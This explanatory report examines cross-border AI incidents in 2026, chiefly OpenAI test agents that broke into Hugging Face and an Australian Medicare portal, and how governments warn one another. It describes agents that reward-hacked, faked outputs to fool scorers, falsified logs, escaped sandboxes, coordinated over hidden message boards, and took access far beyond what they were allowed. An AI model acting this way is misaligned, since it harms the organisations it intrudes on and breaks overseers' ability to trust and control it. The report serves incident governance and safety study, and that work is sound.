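# How AI incidents cross borders, and how governments warn each other about them

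## What makes an AI incident cross-border

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was testing bypassed the access controls on an Australian government health statistics website and opened files that were not public. The site holds only aggregate figures on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), so the agent exposed no patient's history. Australia's prime minister still raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive. The incident was cross-border because the server belonged to the Australian government, while the company that built and ran the agent answered to the US government.

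An AI incident is cross-border when the harm falls in a country other than the one where the developer built the AI system or where someone was running it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that governments commissioned, treats this as ordinary, since customers in one jurisdiction often use systems that companies in another have built. Governments have had rules for decades on warning each other about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents, but they are only starting to write them for AI.

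### Agents, models and incidents

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The agent in the Australian case was doing routine research into public spending on medicine, and the break-in was one of the steps it took.

An agent is "rogue" when it acts outside what its developer and its user intended. The word doesn't imply malice, but some researchers still dislike it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered a break-in that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) that people had chosen to switch off safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. In the same article Colin Shea-Blymyer,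 who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, said that the agent had carried out the hack by itself, as far as anyone could tell. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI's staff asked for complex attacks inside a test environment that they believed was sealed, but nobody asked for an attack on another company. "Rogue" is a fair word for agents that went beyond their instructions in this way, but using it doesn't settle how much blame belongs to the people who set up the test.

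A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Most companies that build one keep it on servers they control and sell access to it, so they can log what the model does and switch it off. But anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall it and has no record of what others do with it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that during the company's own investigation, the hosted frontier models its staff first tried blocked their requests, because the safety filters could not distinguish studying an attack from mounting one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in-house.

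In the broad sense most useful for events that cross borders, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or gains unauthorised access. Laws and databases use other definitions, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act has a similar list for what it calls a "serious incident", but sets higher thresholds, such as a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, covers the loss of control of a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury.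 It also covers a model that deceives its developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe.

Those texts mostly do not cover the Australian case. Nobody was hurt, and the portal kept working. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. An official following the European or Californian wording could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to report, even though a foreign company's software had entered a government server without permission. The definition therefore has to include unauthorised access.

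Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. By 26 September 2026 OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its models' behaviour, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). An affected government might know of a single odd login, and only the developer was in a position to know that there were a hundred.

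### Four places

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) defines cross-border AI harms as those whose impacts, scale or causal chains extend beyond one state's territory. One small example it gives is the mayor of an Australian region who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely tied him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it would first have raised the questions of which country's courts had jurisdiction and which country's law applied. That dispute involved two countries, but others could involve more. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI systems that act on the physical world, points out that development, integration, deployment and maintenance can each happen in a different country.

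For incidents that spread through computer networks, four locations matter most:

- where the developer has its headquarters (its government is the home government);
- where the model is running, usually a data centre;
- where the victim is (its government is the affected government);
- where the victim keeps its data, or where its suppliers are.

Suppose a developer in California is testing a new agent on rented servers in Finland. The agent's task is to compile hospital waiting times from around the world. A hospital group in Chile publishes some of its figures and keeps the rest behind a login. The agent finds a working password that a careless programmer once posted online, signs in, and copies records so fast that the booking system fails. The hospital group rents that system from a software company in Brazil, whose other customers lose their bookings as well.

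| Place | What its government can see | What its government can order |
|---|---|---|
| United States (developer) | The agent's instructions and logs, if the company reports them or officials demand them | The developer to stop the agent, keep its records and fix the fault, as far as US law allows |
| Finland (servers) | Who rented the machines, and the traffic leaving them | The data centre to disconnect the machines or preserve what is on them |
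| Chile (victim) | Failed bookings, and a login from a Finnish address with a valid password | The hospital to disconnect and change its passwords; the police to open an inquiry |
| Brazil (supplier) | The supplier's access records, and the other customers who lost service | The supplier to close the account, restore service and tell its customers |

The exact powers depend on each country's law, but the pattern would hold almost anywhere. The damage is in Chile, but investigators there would have very little information about what caused it. They would probably write to Finland, where officials would find that the customer was American. Only then would anyone question the company that could stop the agent with one command. The United States could order the company to do this at once, but its officials may not know that anything has happened in Chile. If the agent had run on an open-weight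 model downloaded by an unknown person, the American row of the table would be nearly empty, because the developer would have no logs to hand over and no way to stop the agent.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) treats this split, in which no single party can see both the source of the risk and the damage, as one of three conditions that together justify raising the alarm before anyone has confirmed harm. The other two are that there is little time to step in and that severe and irreversible harm is likely without action. The split exists in the invented hospital example and also existed in Australia, where the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

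An incident that affects four countries does not always require action from all four governments. Gomez and colleagues use a more practical test, which is whether containing the incident requires international coordination. If the Californian developer notices the runaway copying within minutes, stops it and phones the hospital, no government needs to act, even though the harm has crossed a border. Coordination also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among them a loss of national freedom to act and long negotiations between governments that want different things. The case for involving another government is strongest when it controls something the victim's government needs and cannot get for itself, such as the logs or the ability to shut the system down.

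### Accident, misuse and state attack

The Chilean investigators would also not know what kind of event they were looking at. In an accident, neither the developer nor the user meant the harm. In misuse, a person uses a model for their own harmful purpose, such as stealing patient records for ransom. In a state attack, a government or someone working for it directs the model against another country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, made a simpler division in an interview with the American broadcaster VOA, between accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Separating misuse from state attacks is useful because the responses differ so much. The affected government would ask another country's police for help against a criminal, but it would hardly ask the police of a state that it suspected of the attack.

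From the victim's side, all of these can look the same. A server's logs record what someone did, not what anyone told them to do, and a stolen password works equally well for a thief, a spy and a malfunctioning agent. The Hugging Face break-in is the best available evidence of this. The company's notice of 16 July 2026 refers throughout to an "attacker", and its staff had reported the matter to law enforcement. They had recovered more than 17,000 recorded actions, some of which they judged to be decoys, but still did not know which model was responsible. The company reasonably but wrongly suggested in the notice that it was either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

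Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, came closer. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that the agent's sophistication made him suspect a leading AI laboratory. But he ruled out malice only after OpenAI had come forward and he had spent a day working with its staff. OpenAI's account of its own test settled the question, and the victim could not have learned this from its own servers. OpenAI itself first treated the episode mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as quoted in MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

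VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Investigators normally treat a cover-up as a sign of guilt, but if an agent that nobody told to attack can also hide what it did, they can no longer use concealment to tell an accident from a crime.

All of this took days even though it happened between two American companies that were willing to talk to each other. If the victim were in China and the developer in the United States, or the reverse, the victim's government would have to decide whether to believe a rival's explanation. It would have reason to doubt that the incident was an accident. The ten cases that Gomez and colleagues used to test their criteria include a state-sponsored espionage operation that relied on AI and an influence campaign that Russian military intelligence paid for. A government that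 had launched an attack on purpose would also have good reason to blame a rogue AI agent. The victim's government would therefore need evidence that the incident was an accident, and the developer would hold most of it.

### Why the United States and China dominate the subject

The United States and China build the strongest models, and American companies lead. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chinese developers are especially strong in open-weight models, which The Korea Times describes as cheaper than the American frontier models and almost as good. The companies that Cyprus Mail names as having disclosed agents entering outside systems (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) are all American, though other companies' agents may have done the same without the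 companies disclosing it. Most other countries are affected by models built elsewhere. A country without an AI industry is still exposed if it has websites that models find useful. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI explained the number of government and university sites affected by saying that research tasks often send models to authoritative public sources. The United States has victims too, including the Commerce and Education departments, according to press reports. But American officials can summon the developer, while Australian officials could complain to it and investigate what it had done to Australian servers.

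The United States and China use different terms for the technology. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an incident channel to tell each other about AI incidents, and each government published its own account of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts. The American one refers to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to adopt the American term, but the Chinese government's text does not use it.

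President Trump made "super intelligence" (SI) the official American term for AI with an executive order on 29 September, which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some American agencies still writing "AI" in December. Most engineers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order gives the term the meaning that American law already gives to "artificial intelligence", according to the text in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. For now, then, an SI incident and an AI incident are the same thing. The order also tells the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition and to consider whether it should go further than the old one. If Congress adopted a different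 definition, the two governments' promises to warn each other could cover different things.

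## AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026

The two best-documented intrusions of 2026 both happened during OpenAI's internal testing, where agents ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. In July, agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. Three weeks earlier, an agent looking up health statistics had got into the Australian government's Medicare portal, though nobody knew it yet. The Hugging Face case is much better documented, because both companies published technical reports and OpenAI let outside researchers read its agents' logs, but the Australian case shows what can happen when the victim is abroad and hasn't noticed the intrusion.

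### Hugging Face, July 2026

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find a weakness in software and write code that exploits it. An agent proves it has succeeded by producing a "flag", a secret string it should be able to get only by carrying out the attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. It left out the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure the most they could do.

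Two models were involved. The main one was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to persist with long tasks and work alongside other agents. Only a few employees used it, and the company never meant to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that was running with reduced safeguards in this incident.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the trouble back to May, when agents in training could not finish some tasks because they could not reach a file. On 12 May one agent needed a protein database file and left a note on an internal server that many agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day another agent needed the same file, guessed that it might have come from Hugging Face, and searched there using a login credential that somebody had left exposed online. Other agents found the notes and added their own, until the server became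 a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI had seen signs of both the note-sharing and the unauthorised internet access. If unauthorised access counts as an incident, the first one at Hugging Face came about two months before the break-in that made the news.

OpenAI had more warnings after that. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about ExploitGym agents probing the company's internal network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed the shared server by overloading it, and staff then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff took the server offline, blocked the routes to the internet that they knew about and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had built a new message board and found another way out to the internet.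 OpenAI writes that its incident managers had not understood what the message board was, and concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

On 27 July Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the first hostile action came on 9 July and the last on 13 July, after the security team cut off network access. The agents did most of their work within one day.

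The agents got into Hugging Face's systems with login details that its users had left exposed and through weaknesses in the company's own software. By OpenAI's count, they ran commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They also collected passwords and keys for other parts of the company's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. One agent submitted a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached a product. The agents went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

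The only Hugging Face customer content that the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Outside Hugging Face, the agents used a customer's account at a software storage company, which OpenAI doesn't name, to hold tools and stolen credentials. They also took over an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company, and worked from there.

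### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Two days later OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity on its own network. Agents in the test environment were by then breaking into OpenAI's internal systems, but staff did not at first connect this with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because it knew the intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server. The address alone could equally have meant that an unknown attacker was passing through OpenAI's machines, but together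 with the matching credentials it pointed to a single incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

The developer took eleven days from the first hostile action to recognise that its own agents were responsible, and it discovered this while investigating something else. Once the two companies shared information, they matched the events quickly because Hugging Face had noticed the theft and knew which credentials had been stolen. A victim that had not noticed the theft would have had no such information to share.

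### What caused the behaviour

OpenAI's explanation begins with reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing the task as its designers intended. AI developers train agents partly by reinforcement, in which software scores the agent's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. One agent in training had to recreate a program that it wasn't supposed to see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, submitted an exact copy and received the reward. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that such cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the July models.

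Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and the test's creators had warned that some tasks might have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. The company had trained the research model to be persistent, so it kept working after a less persistent model would have given up, and messages from other agents then gave it something to try.

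OpenAI invited outsiders to check part of this. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, but the Greek news site Newsbeast, in *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, gives the exact figure as 688. Each agent was supposed to be working alone, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, according to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

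OpenAI says that the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks, but the reviewers describe a slightly different motive. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three reviewers, explains in a summary of the report that the agents had a general way of producing the flags within about four hours. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so much of their later work went into making the cheating look honest. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack, according to the written reasoning that the models produce as they work, was to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some did look for solutions to particular tasks, so OpenAI's account isn't wrong, but it omits this more common motive.

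More than 7% of the records the reviewers examined contained faked outputs, but both OpenAI and the reviewers concluded that the agents were nearly always trying to deceive the scoring software rather than people.

The reviewers later found that many agents wrote explicitly that an attack on Hugging Face was outside the bounds of their test but, with few exceptions, took part anyway. This does not fit Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not even have considered their work cheating. The later evidence does fit a remark in the same article by Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees behind the timeline, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

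OpenAI chose the scope of the outside review, which covered the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The reviewers, who were not paid, did not examine the company's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. They had too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their warning that they had not noticed the model lying in its analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it". The review gives reasonable outside support for the numbers of agents and the agents' stated reasons. Two companies have given accounts of what happened inside Hugging Face, and these agree on the main points. OpenAI is the only source for the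 explanation that attributes the agents' behaviour to their training.

The main harm in this case was to another American company. According to Schneier on Security, the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis".

### The Australian Medicare portal

The agent that entered the Australian portal had not been told to hack anything. It was working on a research question as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the insurance scheme, and found a way around the portal's refusals.

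| Date (2026) | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the intrusion in a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and intelligence agency | 89 |
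| 19 September | Word has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 93 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident in New York | 97 |

The intrusion went unnoticed for 54 days, and OpenAI then took another 30 to tell anyone in Australia. Australian ministers and most newspapers use the total of 84 days, which counts from the US date of the intrusion, 18 June, to the Australian date of OpenAI's email, which arrived early on 10 September. The agent got in between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, so the gap is 83 days if either time zone is used for both dates.

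The 54 days OpenAI took to find the intrusion are easier to excuse than the 30 it then took to report it. It found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face affair had prompted it to search its old records, which covered billions of test and training runs. But by then it had a named victim and a fairly clear idea of what its agent had done. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later said that it had wanted to give the agencies a full account and should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). In July, OpenAI had told Hugging Face the same day it saw the connection, when its own investigation had barely begun. Hugging Face was already alarmed and had a public investigation under way,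 whereas Services Australia didn't know about the intrusion into its system.

OpenAI's choice of mailbox added to the delay. The company emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, so nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. Staff then treated it much like any other tip and spent the next working days testing whether the flaw was real. That was sensible for a report of a possible weakness, but OpenAI was also reporting that somebody had already used it. The agency first asked OpenAI for details twelve days after the email, although the company had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its message.

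OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had at least one chance to raise the matter at a higher level, when he met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not bring it up, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian.

### What the agent reached, in two accounts

OpenAI and the Australian government agree that the agent saw no patient's records, but their accounts otherwise differ. In its public statement, which Information Age quoted in September, OpenAI listed only aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. In an earlier email to Services Australia, it said the agent had also read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server and read it back. Writing a file is more serious than reading one, even when the file is harmless, because an intruder who can write to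 a server may be able to change what it does.

The government spoke of public and non-public files on a "non-sensitive" site, and Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the network, Cyprus Mail reported. Ministers also named three other public bodies whose websites the agent might have visited: the Institute of Health and Welfare and two state agencies. Marles said those visits looked "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But according to a timeline that Information Age later drew from official documents, the agent tried to get non-public data from the institute before giving up. Both accounts can be true if "normal" refers to what the agent obtained, but the institute would still want to know about a failed attempt.

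Australia set up a taskforce to review the incident and its own procedures, and opened a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate. Albanese wanted it to find out, among other things, why government systems had missed the intrusion. By early December the government did not appear to have published any conclusions. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, had tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request. They are good evidence of who knew what and when, but they don't give a technical account of the break-in. The claim that the agent left nothing harmful behind still depends largely on OpenAI's review. Gallagher has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer and better-protected government site. It is still unclear whether anyone broke Australian law.

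### Other intrusions

ITPro reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of misbehaving agents the week before Australia's announcement. Outsiders discovered a further case by chance. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were looking things up on the web for a timed task. OpenAI had allowed them to read the internet but not to write to it. They found a way to post on the wiki anyway, and used it to swap answers and tips for getting round their restrictions.

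The wiki's users were mostly German and its servers seem to be in Austria, so this is a second case with a foreign victim. The harm was slight. The agents filled a nearly abandoned site with notes, which its moderators had to delete. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers could read the agents' posts but not their private reasoning. Their best guess is that OpenAI intervened, because the posts dropped off a day after its employees found out. The researchers consider these agents distinct from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

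Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cyber security test in May 2026, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on the Ukrainian site bzh.life. The article does not say which countries the companies are in. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and Meta has also disclosed an intrusion by its agents. Newsbeast lists the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies whose models have been involved in similar incidents.

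There had been some warning of this. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a study of risks from the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had faked results or tried to hide what they had done, which need not harm anyone outside the company. Others had escaped from their test environments, which is how the attack on Hugging Face began.

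Of these victims, only the Australian government and the wiki are clearly foreign. The 100-odd organisations that OpenAI had warned by late September very likely include more foreign victims, because its agents often looked for official statistics and other reference material.

### How a blocked task becomes an intrusion

The cases are similar. A missing file, a test question with no answer, or a website that refuses a request stops an agent from completing its task. The agent looks for another way to complete it and breaks into somebody else's computer, which happens to hold what the agent needs or at least offers a place to work from.

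A person would see a missing file as a nuisance and a refusal from a government server as an instruction to stop. OpenAI's findings suggest why an agent might treat them alike. When a tool was missing or broken in training, some agents explored their surroundings, found a workaround that nobody had intended and were rewarded for it. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no control for doing so. The agent gave itself full administrator rights over the machine and changed the time that way. It had learned to treat obstacles as part of the exercise, and the reward did not distinguish between OpenAI's systems and other people's.

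The agents were looking for answers to their test, and the victim's location played no part in where they looked. Thieves look for money or data they can sell, and organisations spend their security budgets accordingly. The agents ended up at a statistics portal that ran on dated software and that ministers called non-sensitive, and at a wiki that people had edited about 20 times in ten years. A security department that ranked its systems by their value to criminals would have put both near the bottom. Hugging Face was a more obvious target, but the agents chose it because they thought it might have material on their test.

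OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. This is plausible for an attack on that scale, but it understates the wider risk. The agent in the Medicare case was answering an ordinary research question, and nothing published so far suggests that other agents helped it. OpenAI had already found the Medicare intrusion when it published the "outlier" description on 26 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia.

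OpenAI's claim that such behaviour is rare in any one run is better supported. If each of the 100 or so warned organisations corresponded to one bad run among the billions that OpenAI reviewed, a rough estimate of the rate would be one in ten million or lower. The real rate must be higher, since hundreds of agents joined the Hugging Face attack alone. But even at the lower rate, a company that carries out billions of runs will keep causing intrusions, and they will happen wherever the useful data is held.

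OpenAI also found that when it repeated ExploitGym with the safeguards that surround its public ChatGPT product, including instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for customers but less so for outsiders such as Services Australia, because the agents that caused the trouble were running inside the company without those safeguards. A government can set conditions for the AI products that companies sell in its country, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal was part of an internal test that Australia had no way of knowing about.

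## Harm carried by open-weight models, shared software and data

In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, agents reached their victims from OpenAI's own test systems, so OpenAI could end an intrusion by stopping the agents. An AI system can also do harm abroad without any agent leaving its developer's network. People in another country may run their own copy of the model, install software that someone else's agent has tampered with, or have their data sent to a foreign AI company without their knowledge. The developer can do much less about these harms, and sometimes nothing.

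### Open-weight models

A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in an open-weight model after release cannot recall the model. It can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but the copies that people already have will keep working.

Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can check each request and answer with filters that users cannot alter. Someone who downloads a model gets only the safeguards trained into it, and can remove some of those with further training. CTV News reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, warned a Chinese conference in July 2026 that releasing a model's weights is irreversible and makes its safeguards easier to remove. Chinese regulators review models before release, but their current rules do not cover changes users make afterwards.

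Chinese companies' models account for about 60% of the text that American companies process through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to CTV News. OpenRouter is only one marketplace and probably not typical of American business as a whole. The figure also excludes companies that download a model and run it themselves. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. If one of these models had a serious fault, nobody would have a full list of the people to warn.

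The committee compares the models with the network equipment of the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which took years and billions of dollars to remove from American networks. A company can usually replace a model faster than a phone mast, but only if it knows the model is there, and many companies will have bought it inside another firm's product. The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, which could be true of a model from any country.

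Nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model, though each operator can switch off its own in minutes. Once the files are out, the home government can do little more. CTV News reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese models, in retaliation for American measures. Such limits could cut off Chinese-hosted services and future releases, but every copy already abroad would keep working.

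### How a Chinese model helped Hugging Face

In July, Hugging Face benefited from the same properties. Its staff first tried hosted models, which refused to analyse the break-in because the evidence included real attack commands and malicious code. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". The staff then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), on their own machines, where no provider could refuse the work.

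OODA Loop's *Chinese AI’s role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* identifies the models that refused as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but Sherman describes them as unnamed.

Sherman argues that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of a defence that worked when American products had failed. He is right about this case, but the model's open weights mattered more than its Chinese origin. An American open-weight model of similar ability would have worked just as well, though the House Homeland Security Committee concedes that the United States has no competitive one at the price and performance customers want. Companies that host frontier models could also vet security teams in advance and relax the filters for them. Anthropic already restricts Claude Mythos 5, its model for cybersecurity work, to approved organisations. But Hugging Face needed help within hours, and a vetting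 scheme only helps victims that joined before the break-in.

The House report devotes an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. American lawmakers evidently see Zhipu, whose model helped Hugging Face, as a security concern. A model that will examine malicious code for a defender may also help an attacker write it, and once the model is on a private machine, its developer can't tell which one is using it.

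### Bessent's claims about Chinese models

In October 2026, hackers got into the internet-connected controllers of refrigerators at about 700 supermarkets and the public blood bank in France, and made the refrigerators defrost until the food spoiled. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a speech on 12 November that this was a case of "the Iranians using a Chinese model", according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He called Chinese models dangerous because they "don't have guardrails".

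Eight days later Bessent went further, telling CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. In AsiaOne's account of the same interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said only that attackers are using dangerous Chinese models.

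He may be right about the refrigerators, but he gave no public evidence and did not name the model, according to Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ*. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, has opened an investigation into a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. She cited the hackers' use of Persian and internet addresses traced to Iran, according to World Journal's *美財長指法國超市冰箱遇駭用中國AI模型 揭「最糟糕組合」*. Iran denies involvement. The language and addresses may help identify the hackers, but they are not evidence that the hackers used a particular AI model, or any at all. The hackers changed the refrigerators' settings through a web page, which people can do without AI.

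Attackers also use closed models across borders. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the American company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model Claude for espionage. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes more recent cases. Hackers whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to the Russian state, used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Criminals used Claude to break into a software company and take data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

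Most of the accidents on record also involve American models. Besides OpenAI's cases, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic later counted four. In all of them, an outside partner had set up the test wrongly, so the model was online even though it had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* names only one Chinese company, Moonshot AI, among those that have disclosed misbehaving agents.

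The published record undercounts attacks that use open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, so it does not prove that American models are more dangerous. Anthropic caught the Russian-linked hackers because they were working on its servers. If they had downloaded an open-weight model instead, no company would have been watching, and investigators might never have learned that AI was involved.

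Bessent is also partly right about guardrails, although he overstates the point. Many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training, according to industry observers cited by CTV News. People whose requests are refused by one model do look for a more permissive one. Anthropic describes a platform for life-science researchers whose developer used more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't name those models.

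China's Foreign Ministry had been answering similar charges for weeks. When Reuters asked on 8 October about the use of Chinese AI in cyberattacks, spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China opposes both hacking and false information spread for political ends, Báo Mới reports. The next day, asked about American hacking allegations, Mao urged the United States to drop its "double standards" and hold talks on an equal footing, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to build relationship characterized by peace, stability, mutual respect* (2026). When Britain's cyber security agency warned in November about Chinese hacking with AI, Mao responded that the risk is common to all countries and needs new rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

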